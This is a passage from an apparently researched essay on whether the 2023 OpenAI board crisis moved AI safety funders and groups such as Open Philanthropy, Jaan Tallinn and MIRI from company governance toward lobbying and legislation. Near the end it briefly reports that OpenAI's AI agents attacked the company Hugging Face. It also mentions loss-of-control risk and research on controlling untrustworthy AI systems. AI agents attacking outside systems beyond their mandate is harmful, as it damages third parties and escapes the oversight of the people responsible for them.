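Auditors, incident reports and protected employees would give people outside the company the reliable information that OpenAI's directors lacked. But the directors also lacked the practical power to enforce a decision, and a regulator who learns from an audit that a model is dangerous would still need a legal way to stop its release. California and other states have since put versions of several of these proposals into law.

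Toner was still defending the dismissal in November 2026 on a podcast from The Verge, a technology news site. According to Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026), she said that she would of course make the same decision again. She also said that the world is in a bad position if its hopes depend on one person being trustworthy, so she favors different structures that involve more people. Lostri and colleagues recalled Altman once making a similar point about himself, saying that it was important for the board to be able to fire him because "no one person" should be trusted to control AI.

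In the same interview, Toner criticized people in AI safety who call certain capabilities too dangerous and want to act before those capabilities spread. She thought these people underestimated society's ability to adapt. Even after losing her board seat, she evidently did not advocate the strictest available controls.

### Whether Toner had changed her mind

Toner supported government action long before the board fight. In July 2021, two months before she joined OpenAI's board, she and a colleague at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology urged the US government to help collect information about AI accidents and near misses. This was an early version of the incident reporting she proposed in 2024. In June 2023 she co-wrote an article in Foreign Affairs arguing that regulating AI would not set the United States back in its competition with China.

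Helen Toner was already working in policy while she served on OpenAI's board. Throughout her time as a director, she worked at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which has informed lawmakers and government agencies since 2019 and which she now runs. She continued that work after losing the board seat, so she did not move from companies to government because of the defeat.

Her expectations of companies did change. Her October 2023 paper, as Fortune put it, cast Anthropic's approach to safety in a better light than OpenAI's. Such a comparison is useful only if companies differ in how much they restrain themselves and outsiders can learn something from the difference. Seven months later she argued that voluntary restraint would fail under pressure even in a company designed to preserve it. Her pessimism may also have a personal source, because she says Altman responded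 to the paper by lying to other directors to get her off the board.

McCauley is harder to judge because she has said much less in public about regulation. The Economist article may represent a larger change for her.

### The same conclusion from outside the company

Less than a week after the board fight ended, Lostri and colleagues had already called meaningful self-regulation through "clever corporate forms" a chimera, arguing that AI companies have no credible way to commit to moving slowly. One reason they gave was that skilled people will be reluctant to work for a company whose board might destroy it for the sake of the mission when a competitor offers them secure jobs building products. They took no position on whether regulation was a good idea overall or what it should look like. Jaan Tallinn, a prominent funder of AI safety work, made a similar point at the time about the fragility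 of voluntary governance.

Their account of the cause has held up less well. They admitted that the details were sketchy but assumed that the directors had dismissed Altman for not being cautious enough. The later review and testimony point mainly to distrust, which makes the episode a poor example of a company choosing between safety and sales. But their point about commitment doesn't depend on the directors' motive, because the board could not make the dismissal last, whatever the reason for it.

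Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard professor who studies corporate governance, reached the same conclusion with an argument that depends less on what happened at OpenAI. Board Agenda, a magazine for company directors, described it in December 2023. He thought a company that is serious about a social purpose must limit the power of both its investors and its executives. Even then, he argued, the profit motive tends to weaken the structure the founders created, a process that the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call "amoral drift". Tallarita said nobody had found a design that prevents this drift, though he did not rule one out.

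Tallarita added that if an AI system became uncontrollable, it would be too late for a safety-minded board to "pull the plug". This objection would hold even with an honest chief executive and a united board, because it concerns the size of the danger. He concluded that good corporate governance can help during a transitional phase but cannot be "a long-term substitute for the public governance of catastrophic risks".

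People were still drawing this lesson from OpenAI three years later, with newer examples. Koch (2026) argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the company's latest firings exposed the risks of self-policing. Koch helps whistleblowers at AI companies speak out, so he sees internal checks fail more often than he sees them work.

### How much one board can prove

Before November 2023, a funder could reasonably believe that directors with the final legal say over an AI company could exercise it. OpenAI showed that this was not always true when its directors fired Sam Altman and had to accept his return within five days. Anyone who now proposes a similar arrangement has to explain how the board would keep the staff and money it needs after an unpopular decision.

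Showing that no board could succeed is much harder, and the participants disagree about how close this one came. Murati said in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if Altman had not returned, and that she had acted quickly to prevent this. Toner had testified that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind was blowing, without realizing that she was the wind. Both remarks appear in 凤凰网's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report based on Bloomberg's coverage. If Toner is right, the directors might have won with one executive's support, so their defeat is weak evidence about boards in general. But if Murati is right, they could have kept Altman out only by letting the company collapse, which suggests that the structure could not work.

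The same doubt applies to the premise that OpenAI had the best chance of governing itself. Its charter was unusually strong, but the company depended heavily on one investor and on its staff. A company with a weaker charter might have more investors, calmer employees and more experienced directors. Nobody can tell from OpenAI's case alone how well such a company would govern itself.

The board fight also cannot show that governments would do better. Directors gave way to commercial pressure, but legislators face it too, from companies that lobby them and spend money on elections. Toner and McCauley recognized this when they warned against letting AI companies shape their own rules. To justify moving money from boards to laws, a funder would need some evidence that legislators resist this pressure better than directors do. In November 2023, the United States had no frontier AI law that could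 provide such evidence.

### Lessons that kept companies in view

Some observers, including Tallarita, thought that AI companies needed better boards. He argued that directors who are independent of executives and investors still need a reason to pursue the social goal, such as outside scrutiny of their decisions or specially designed incentives. He also wanted more "cognitive distance", meaning directors who see the risks differently from the people building the technology. He thought the board that dismissed Altman may have had too little of it because it contained so many AI experts, and that the business people who replaced them might have too little as well. He saw making safety profitable as the best hope for private governance, because directors would then not have to work against the profit motive.

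Adding independent board members may not be enough if they cannot dissent openly. According to Farrow, one director apparently wanted to vote against OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company but was recorded as abstaining after a lawyer warned that opposition could attract too much scrutiny. If this account is accurate, the director left no public sign of the objection.

Others preferred to pressure companies from outside the boardroom. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Rob Wiblin argued for more employees who object or resign publicly, more investigative journalism and more informed critics. Wiblin hosts the podcast of 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good. He thought such work had achieved a lot for modest effort, because many people at AI companies want to do the right thing and because the companies fear losing staff. He also thought events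 were moving so fast that there would often be no time to wait for legislation.

Wiblin's strategy relies on the power that defeated OpenAI's board, the ability of skilled employees to leave. In 2023 employees threatened to leave unless the chief executive was brought back, and Wiblin hopes they will use the same threat to demand safer conduct. That is plausible, but employees with large shareholdings may hesitate to damage their own company. It is also hard to know which improvements companies would have made without the criticism. One of Wiblin's targets was a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated, so pressure on a company can also be a way to influence legislation.

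Safety oversight through board seats also continued. Paul Christiano, who advised Open Philanthropy when it made its 2017 grant to OpenAI, joined OpenAI's nonprofit board in September 2026 to serve on its Safety and Security Committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He joined because he thought OpenAI could still reduce the risk significantly, but he asked the rest of the world to judge the company by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

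## Where the funders put their money before and after 2023

On 21 November 2023, while OpenAI's directors and staff were still fighting over Sam Altman, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn told a reporter that the crisis exposed "the fragility of voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes". EA is effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate where donations will do the most good and has close ties to AI safety. "So the world should not rely on such governance working as intended," Tallinn added. He has put millions into AI startups and charities linked to effective altruism, according to Semafor's *The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy* (2023).

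However, Tallinn did not say what the world should rely on instead, or announce that he would move any money. He also told Semafor that he was still confused about what had happened, and he pointed to a prediction market whose bettors rated the affair as bad for AI risk.

### Tallinn's shares and grants

In 2021 Tallinn invested in Anthropic's first large funding round, alongside Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants. Tallinn believed that Anthropic's founders did not want venture capitalists' pursuit of profit to shape their early strategy. Choosing sympathetic investors is a voluntary way of governing a company, and it has some of the fragility he later complained about, because a growing AI company soon needs money from less sympathetic investors too.

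People often ask Tallinn why he invests in a technology that worries him. In an online discussion some time after the board fight, he said his policy was roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He argued that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, so Anthropic would have existed without his investment. He also gives more as his wealth grows, and he thought the world would need his donations most if AI advanced quickly, which is when his shares would be worth the most.

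Tallinn conceded several points to his critics. One person had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic partly to avoid seeming to approve of its plans, and Tallinn said the same concern had given him pause. He agreed that nobody can be sure whether the safety work he pays for outweighs the extra competition his investments encourage. He also admitted that startup shares are hard to sell, so his plan works badly if very powerful AI arrives soon. Still, he did not think the world would obviously be better if he had declined to invest.

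Much of Tallinn's giving goes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Another participant in the discussion counted $16 million of grants from the fund in 2022 and $41 million in 2024, and Tallinn replied that the list of grants omitted about half of his philanthropy. Those totals cover research as well as policy, but the fund has supported several 501(c)(4) advocacy groups. Tallinn's published priorities included legal liability for AI developers, certification of data centers and a global off-switch for AI, most of which governments would have to impose.

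Tallinn therefore has the motive that the usual account of the shift requires, and he paid for work on government. But he also kept defending his investments in AI companies, so he seems to have worked through companies and government at the same time.

### Open Philanthropy's policy money before the board fight

Open Philanthropy was already funding policy work on a large scale while Holden Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board. In 2019 it made the founding grant of about $55 million, nearly twice what it had given OpenAI, to Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), where Helen Toner worked. It renewed its support in 2021.

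Open Philanthropy explained its thinking in 2020 in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*. Its model of success was a nuclear security program. In 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up, two American foundations funded research on what might happen to its nuclear weapons. The researchers briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who introduced a law later that year to help former Soviet states secure and dismantle the stockpile. By 2013 the program had dismantled or eliminated more than 7,600 warheads. Open Philanthropy used the example to show that a modest research grant could lead to a very effective law, without claiming that AI resembled loose nuclear weapons.

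The same account lists 37 grants from 2015 to 2020 that were at least partly meant to improve AI governance. Open Philanthropy guessed that 22 of them went almost entirely to that purpose, including 14 in 2020. Recipients included the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advises the US government, and several Washington think tanks. The list also includes the 2017 OpenAI grant, as one that went partly to governance. Open Philanthropy used "governance" to cover company rules as well as laws, so it counted its board seat and its think tank grants as parts of one program.

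Funding policy work did not necessarily mean asking for regulation. The funder said in 2020 that it did not know whether tighter rules in the United States and Europe would reduce the danger or push AI development toward countries with lower safety standards. Semafor cited a study by UCLA and Princeton researchers that found many of the AI safety community's policy recommendations amounted to leaving companies unregulated or letting them regulate themselves. Before November 2023, a funder could therefore spend heavily in Washington and still expect companies to do much of the safety work voluntarily.

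By 2023 some of the proposals had become more specific. In a newsletter that year, before the board fight, Open Philanthropy pointed readers to 12 tentative policy ideas from Luke Muehlhauser, who ran its AI governance grants.

### The reasons it gave for growing

Alexander Berger became Open Philanthropy's sole chief executive in July 2023. In March 2024 he published *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, his first annual review after the OpenAI board fight. The funder was expanding its work on global catastrophic risks, which include AI and engineered pandemics. Berger (2024) traced the expansion to a review of priorities that had begun at the end of 2022, almost a year before OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman.

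The main cause he gave was the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in late 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been a major donor in the same fields, and Open Philanthropy had expected him to give tens of billions of dollars. Once it no longer expected that money, Open Philanthropy cut its estimate of future funding for catastrophic risks by more than half. It assumes by default that the benefit of money in a field grows with the logarithm of the total, so if the total halves, the next dollar does twice as much good.

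Berger also thought that AI policy had become more tractable. He pointed to new legislation, high-level international meetings and the safety institutes that governments were setting up. This resembles the supposed shift toward government, but the reason was that governments had become interested in AI, largely because of products such as ChatGPT. Their interest made policy grants more promising whether or not company boards worked. A fall in Open Philanthropy's assets also affected the decision, mainly by weakening the case for marginal grants in global health.

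Grants had hardly begun to increase by the time of the board fight in November 2023. Open Philanthropy lifted a pause on new commitments to catastrophic risks early that year, but Berger said the year's expansion was more about hiring than grantmaking, which "hasn't increased much yet". The funder had been preparing to increase grants since the previous winter, though a later increase could easily look like a reaction to the board fight.

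Berger (2025) wrote in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that there was "less policy appetite for AI safety and security" in 2024 than in 2023, citing the California governor's veto of a safety bill as an example. The governance team continued to support work on national policy. It also supported "effective industry self-governance", which Toner and McCauley had said could not withstand commercial pressure.

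By 2026 the reasons had changed again. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger said that more capable AI models had made it easier to test safety techniques by experiment, so a lack of money and talent now limited the research more than a lack of ideas did. Later that year, in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving's head of AI grantmaking said that AI seemed to be advancing faster than expected, and also wanted to build up organizations before a wave of new donations arrived.

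Neither of these 2026 publications mentions the board fight. In March 2024, when the fight was four months old and still in the news, Berger also did not mention it among his reasons for revising the funder's priorities. Open Philanthropy had reason to be discreet, since Toner was a former employee and its main donor had invested in one of OpenAI's competitors. But Berger gave detailed reasons for the change, and most of them predate the board fight.

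### Grants by year

The funder's published figures cover technical research more fully than policy. The table compares some of its governance and policy grants with its wider spending. The count for 2020 comes from Open Philanthropy's list, and the wider figures for 2022 and 2023 come from Berger's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* and the review that followed it. The two 2025 grants appear in Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* and *FAR.AI*, which copy the funder's descriptions. The other recent figures are from Coefficient Giving.

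| Year | Governance and policy | Wider spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Founding grant to CSET, about $55 million | – |
| 2020 | 17 grants wholly or partly for governance | – |
| 2021 | Renewed support for CSET | – |
| 2022 | – | Over $650 million for all causes |
| 2023 | – | Over $750 million for all causes, with little growth in catastrophic risks |
| 2024 | First open call for governance proposals | $46 million for technical AI safety; $168 million including security and fieldbuilding |
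| 2025 | $11.5 million over two years to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy; $28.7 million over three years to FAR.AI, partly for governance | $157 million for technical AI safety; $351 million including security and fieldbuilding |
| 2026 | Open call closed in January; new head of US policy in July | Over $1 billion expected for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding |

A dash means the figure is missing, not that the funder gave nothing. The middle column also lists individual grants and events, so it cannot show whether policy's share of the budget rose or fell.

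The clearest change is that grants for technical research more than tripled in a year. Grants for security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people) also grew. An older analysis, *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, drew a trend line through 107 of the funder's AI grants and projected about $105 million for 2025, in 2020 dollars. The categories don't match exactly, but the funder committed $351 million in 2025, far above the projection, and none of it was officially for policy.

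Some recent technical grants are much larger than the policy grants that can be itemized. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million in 2026 for Resolution, a new alignment research organization, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control. For policy work, Open Philanthropy gave $6 million to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center sometime after July 2024. The Centre for the Governance of AI, or GovAI, received about $3 million after November 2024, according to Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, make most of these gifts. Open Philanthropy also recommended $3 million over two years for the Center for Responsible Innovation, which promotes AI as a political issue. Its *Safe AI Forum Operating Expenses* records a further recommendation of about $1.2 million for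 policy work at the Safe AI Forum. These are examples, and the full policy budget is certainly larger.

The labels also don't cleanly separate governance funding from other safety funding. The FAR.AI grant pays for both technical researchers and a governance team. Berger credited Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, to the governance team in 2025, but its $68 million renewal appeared the next year in an announcement about growth in AI safety generally. Multi-year grants make funding look larger in the year of the award and smaller in the years after. The public database mostly omits money that the funder directs on behalf of other donors, which came to about 15 percent of the total in 2024. Berger warned that the database gave "an increasingly inaccurate picture" of the work.

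Open Philanthropy had almost no money in company governance after its OpenAI grant ran out, so even complete data would not show it withdrawing funds from that area in November 2023. After 2023, funding grew in nearly every area, and technical research grew fastest among the areas for which Open Philanthropy has published figures.

### Company policies and the Washington office

Coefficient Giving's governance team launched its first open call for proposals in 2024, soon after the board fight. The *Request for Proposals* lists six subjects. One of them, "frontier company policy", covers practices that companies "could volunteer or be required to implement", such as tests of dangerous capabilities, outside audits, incident reports and commitments to stop if a model crosses a danger line. Other subjects include detailed proposals for governments, international agreements and law.

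The funder was still willing to pay for work on voluntary company rules after OpenAI's board had lost, but it had not gone back to buying influence on a board. An outside researcher who designs a good audit can offer it to five companies and a legislature, and has no board seat for a chief executive to take away. The main objection to the 2017 grant does not apply to this kind of work, though a company can still ignore the result.

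The call closed for all six subjects on 25 January 2026, so the closure is no sign that Coefficient Giving had given up on companies. It said it wanted its staff to look for important gaps instead of sorting applications, and that it expected its governance giving to keep growing.

Coefficient Giving made its clearest move toward Washington in July 2026, when *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026) announced that Watney, a co-founder of the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, would run its US AI policy grants and its own relations with government. He would also oversee a fund for economic growth. The post was new, but Muehlhauser had already been running the grants as part of his wider team. He helped recruit Watney and kept international policy.

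Other recruits had come from government in the previous year or so. Melanie Harris, who joined in April 2025, had worked at the White House budget office, the Defense Department and a House committee (Coefficient Giving, *Melanie Harris*). Zachary Atran, an adviser, came from a congressman's office in March 2026 (Coefficient Giving, *Zachary Atran*), and Pavan Chima, a former British diplomat, joined in April (Coefficient Giving, *Pavan Chima*). In July 2026, Coefficient Giving was advertising for more grantmakers and a chief of staff in Washington.

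The funder's policy staff did increase, but the increase came one and a half to nearly three years after the OpenAI board fight, when the funder was hiring for almost every program. Anyone who attributes the increase to that fight would need to explain the delay.

### Karnofsky's route

Holden Karnofsky, who held Open Philanthropy's seat on OpenAI's board, is hard to fit into an account of people leaving companies for government. He made two career decisions in 2023 before the OpenAI board fight. He first took three months' leave to study safety standards that could stop AI companies from releasing dangerous systems, according to Open Philanthropy. In July he stepped down as its co-chief executive to work on AI risk full time.

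In April 2024 Karnofsky moved to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington. Berger (2024), in *Holden Karnofsky is Leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment*, quoted him describing the new work as "a continuation of the work I've been doing over the last ~year". This suggests that the former director was not turning to policy because the company route had failed, although the dates alone might give that impression. He planned to study which AI capabilities could lead to a catastrophe, how to spot them early and how to protect systems that have them. Companies could adopt the answers voluntarily, or governments could require them.

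Karnofsky later joined Anthropic, where his wife, Daniela Amodei, is president. He had served on the board of a competitor and then worked at a think tank. His new job came without a board vote, but taking it suggests that he still thought safety work inside a company was worth doing. His family ties make his case unusual and hard to generalize from.

### Who pays for lobbying

When the Center for AI Policy, a Washington organization that lobbied Congress for strict AI laws, ran out of money in 2025, it blamed funders' willingness to support policy work without paying for lobbying. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, wrote that it had failed to get funding from "traditional donors" and would have to close if it did not find more within 30 days. The AI newsletter Transformer soon reported the closure in *The moratorium fight continues*. According to the center's *AI Policy Weekly #77*,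 the staff finished estimating the cost of their proposed law in their last normal week.

That law would have required licenses and independent audits for the most advanced AI and given the government emergency powers. *And the need for more AIS advocacy work* (2025), by a former staff member, reports that the group held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff in about two years and that three offices accepted its changes to their draft bills. The group did not get the law it wanted, and the former staff member admitted that nobody really knew how much the group had achieved.

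The author did not put all the blame on funders. People who knew the funding world had partly persuaded the author that the center's own failings mattered more than any general dislike of advocacy. The center had hired too quickly, put people in unsuitable jobs and lacked technical expertise. Its staff disagreed about direction, and two founding members left early. A funder could reasonably have turned it down for those reasons while supporting other lobbyists.

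The wider complaint was that funders demanded too much of any advocacy group. Green-Lowe estimated that AI governance had three researchers for every advocate, and his former colleague thought the ratio was closer to five to one. The former colleague argued that good proposals do not spread on their own, because a typical congressional aide has perhaps 20 or 30 minutes a year to think about AI. Someone has to turn the research into a bill and bring it to congressional offices.

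The spending estimates are much rougher. The same author found that less than 2 percent of publicly listed AI safety grants went to direct advocacy, then estimated a range of 1 to 15 percent after allowing for unlisted grants and private donors. Somebody familiar with the field suggested 2.5 percent, which would be $20 million a year if total AI safety spending was about $800 million. Some funders say they may not list political grants, so the true figure could be much higher.

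Funders differed a good deal in their support for 501(c)(4) advocacy groups. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had supported the Center for AI Policy, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode, which campaigns on state and federal bills. Open Philanthropy had recommended a large contribution to Americans for Responsible Innovation, another Washington advocacy group, but had publicly listed no other grant of this kind. The Long-Term Future Fund, which pooled smaller donations, had apparently supported no 501(c)(4). It has since closed, having granted just under $35 million from 2017 onward, and EA Funds, which ran it, has replaced it with a fund that covers both technical safety and governance.

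No funder seems to have answered the center by name, so the only sources for their reasoning are what people close to them told the former staff member and what they had written earlier. One worry was that a weak group might use up the little time legislators have for the subject. Another was that lobbying could do lasting harm by making AI safety a partisan cause or by helping to pass a bad law that Congress would be unlikely to repeal.

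Open Philanthropy had worked through the arithmetic of such risks in 2020. A $1 million grant with a 40 percent chance of producing 100 units of benefit, and no effect otherwise, has an expected value of 40 units. A second grant with the same chance of success but also a 20 percent chance of causing 100 units of harm has an expected value of 20 units (0.4 × 100 − 0.2 × 100). It has half the expected value of the first, even though success is twice as likely as harm. Research that fails mostly wastes money, so a funder who reasons this way will tend to prefer research to lobbying.

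The former staff member replied that AI was becoming a political issue anyway. If companies are going to lobby regardless, a funder who stays out avoids blame for a bad law without making one less likely. This is a persuasive argument for paying some advocates, but it doesn't show that the Center for AI Policy was the right one. The calculation also still depends on how often advocacy backfires, and neither side had good evidence about that.

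Tax law also contributed. Donors cannot deduct gifts to a 501(c)(4), and many foundations, workplace matching programs and charitable giving accounts will not fund one. A government relations professional suggested that hostile press coverage of the funders' influence might also have made prominent donors wary of federal lobbying, but did not know whether this had affected the center.

Some readers of the former staff member's article suspected a conflict of interest. Moskovitz owned part of Anthropic and Karnofsky had married its president, so people around Open Philanthropy stood to gain if AI companies did well. The former staff member doubted that profit was the motive and thought some funders more likely trusted the companies to behave responsibly and saw lobbying as premature. In 2025 Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the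 appearance of a conflict, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*. Owning Anthropic shares cannot be the whole explanation, because Tallinn had also invested in the company and his fund still gave money to the Center for AI Policy.

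## Organizations that turned to policy work, and when they decided

By the time OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, AI safety organizations had been appealing to governments in public for about eight months. So had Altman.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Jaan Tallinn co-founded, issued an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not do this quickly. The letter has 31,810 signatures, and the institute published policy recommendations to go with it. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited scientists in the field, signed on 29 March, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023).

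On 16 May Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability. The agency would be able to withdraw the license of a company that broke safety standards. He also favored independent audits.

Two weeks later the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research charity in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it, along with hundreds of scientists and public figures.

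These events make it harder to tell from timing alone when a group decided to change strategy. An organization that hired its first lobbyist in early 2024 may have been reacting to the board fight, or acting on an interest in government that began in spring 2023.

People who wanted regulation in spring 2023 did not necessarily distrust companies. Altman, for example, ran OpenAI. The heads of three frontier developers signed the CAIS statement, which mentions no law and could be satisfied by voluntary work. Even the pause letter was addressed to the laboratories first. Signing a letter takes little effort, so whether organizations then reassigned their staff is a better test of whether they had turned to policy work.

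### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a charity in Berkeley, California, made an unusually clear turn to policy after spending most of two decades on alignment research. In October 2023, weeks before the board fight, MIRI (2023) announced that it had moved toward public communication during the year and that technical research was "no longer our top priority". Malo Bourgon, previously the chief operating officer, had also replaced Nate Soares as its leader, on a trial basis in February and officially in June. Soares wrote that morale had been low in recent years and that he had seen few hopeful paths, but that wider awareness of AI was now "opening up new social and political possibilities".

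MIRI (2024) fully explained its change in strategy in a January 2024 update, which put policy and communications ahead of research. MIRI sought an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. Communications work was meant to support that aim, and research would continue.

MIRI gave two main reasons for turning to policy work. It thought alignment researchers were very unlikely to make enough progress in time to prevent human extinction, and it had found the public and policymakers more receptive than it expected. In March 2023, TIME had published an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a MIRI co-founder, that called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs. The article was TIME's most visited page for a week. MIRI also credited the CAIS statement and public warnings from Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another leading AI scientist, with making extinction a respectable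 subject. Bourgon still wrote that policy work seemed "very unlikely to save us", but every other plan MIRI knew of seemed less likely to succeed.

Bourgon's update does not mention the board fight, though it describes a Senate forum that took place two weeks after Altman's return.

MIRI's past also makes its explanation believable. Its founders set out in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that this was wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. It changed direction several more times, and in December 2020 Soares wrote that the research push it had begun in 2017 had "largely failed". By 2023 MIRI had been looking for a better plan for more than two years. It held no governance seat at a company, so its turn to policy was a move away from its own research rather than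 from companies.

The best argument that the board fight mattered is that MIRI's position changed in the three months between the two announcements. In October, MIRI's staff were still hesitant about dealing with government directly. One of them, answering readers' questions, doubted that talking to policymakers should become an important focus, since it was far outside MIRI's expertise. Another thought a separate policy division was unlikely because MIRI's 501(c)(3) status limited how much it could spend on such work. A reader pointed out that a sister organization under section 501(c)(4) would be fairly easy to set up. By January, policy was first on MIRI's list of objectives.

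Bourgon had just seen senators take notes while the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, asked each guest for the probability of a doomsday scenario, and he named this as an example of what had changed. In October, a staff member had already written that MIRI hoped public demand would lead to laws limiting the training of frontier models and the sale of the most powerful chips. The board fight might still have hardened MIRI's view during those months.

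### What Bourgon told the Senate

Bourgon's statement to the forum, dated 29 November 2023, is useful evidence because he had good reason to mention OpenAI. In *Written statement*, Bourgon (2023) argued that soaring valuations gave AI companies a "nigh-insurmountable" financial incentive to keep building more capable models, even dangerous ones. He acknowledged that some companies had adopted voluntary policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties developing stronger models to stronger safeguards. But he thought these policies were too new to prevent a catastrophe in the near future, and that government should therefore require adequate safeguards.

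Bourgon's argument is close to what Toner and McCauley would write six months later. The board fight had ended a week before his statement and would have been an obvious example, but he did not use it. He may have drafted the statement before the crisis or thought its causes too unclear to cite, but he evidently did not need the example to make his case.

He asked for a new federal office that could license frontier AI development, much as Altman had in May. Until it existed, companies could be required to test their models for dangerous capabilities and report the results to the US government's newly announced safety institute. If the results revealed a national security emergency, the institute could have the power to stop the model's development.

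Bourgon also spotted a gap in the executive order President Biden had signed in October. Developers had to report the results of certain tests, but the wording left it unclear whether they had to run any. He noted that a duty only to report would discourage testing, because a company that ran no tests would have no results to report. His other proposals included a registry of the location, ownership and use of advanced AI chips.

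### Disagreement about the new strategy

Lisa Thiergart, MIRI's research manager, dissented from its turn to policy in a footnote to the January update, six weeks after OpenAI's board lost its dispute with Sam Altman. She accepted that MIRI could help with a short push for regulation, but thought research was what it could do better than others over the longer term. She wanted technical work that would support safety standards. She also expected to achieve more by persuading decision-makers at AI laboratories and building a scientific consensus than by "hoping for substantial regulatory success" over the next one to three years.

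Some readers of the update objected to MIRI's pessimism about research. One argued that perhaps 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, and that many of them thought alike, so their failure was weak evidence on whether the problem could be solved. Scientific progress often looks hopeless until someone finds the right concepts. Another thought MIRI had once been overconfident that it could solve alignment and was now probably overconfident that nobody else could. If these readers are right, MIRI chose its new strategy for a bad reason, but that reason still had nothing to do with company boards.

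### What MIRI's policy work became

MIRI did more than announce the change. In 2024 a member of its communications staff wrote, in an online discussion started by the user Roko, that MIRI had a new communications team and a new Technical Governance Team, and was doing "much less" alignment research than before. MIRI was also doing some work in Washington, within the limits of its tax status. In May that year, MIRI (2024) said its communications aimed to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

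The governance team works out how governments could do that. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) compared four possible futures and listed about 400 research questions about them. In one, which resembles the present, private companies develop AI under light regulation. Barnett and Scher rated its risks of misuse and loss of control as high, and had seen no credible account of how it could remain stable. They also rejected a race by the US government to dominate AI, and a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's projects. They thought only an international halt would keep the risk of catastrophe acceptable.

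Scher, Abecassis and the rest of the team then drafted the agreement itself. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to prohibit any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations. Runs above 10²² would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much computation as the ban would allow. The draft also restricts research on better algorithms, because these can make a model more capable without a larger training run. The team concedes that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

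Their case for government action does not depend on whether company boards work. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A director who persuaded one American company to stop would presumably gain even less time, because its American competitors would carry on. Someone who accepts this reasoning would have preferred a treaty to a board seat even if OpenAI's directors had won.

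MIRI's access to Congress grew long after MIRI decided to seek it. 4o4-ai's *MIRI Newsletter 125*, a second-hand summary of a 2026 MIRI newsletter, reports that Yudkowsky and Soares briefed Senator Bernie Sanders. In April 2026, more than two years after MIRI began working for a halt, Sanders hosted an online forum on the dangers of AI, where he said that in the Senate "there has been no serious discussion about this existential threat" (MIRI, *Announcing*, 2026).

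In autumn 2026 Soares went to Washington to meet one member of the House of Representatives. He told the magazine site Intelligencer, in an interview that thezvi quotes, that about six members came through the room and asked questions such as "How much time do we have?" Soares said he used to have to fight for lawmakers' attention. thezvi credited the change to two events of the previous months: an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on the software company Hugging Face, and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned publicly about extinction. A book that Yudkowsky and Soares published in 2025 had already persuaded one representative, Greg Casar.

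Soares is describing his own success, and a crowded meeting is only an early step toward a law. But his account suggests that an alarming incident did more to win access to Congress than any lesson about corporate governance, and that the people who benefited had started preparing in 2023.

### The Center for AI Safety and Encode

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) lobbies through a separate organization it created, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The date of that decision is less clear than the date of MIRI's. The Action Fund sponsored SB 1047, the California safety bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, so it must have existed by then, but CAIS could have decided to create it before or after the board fight.

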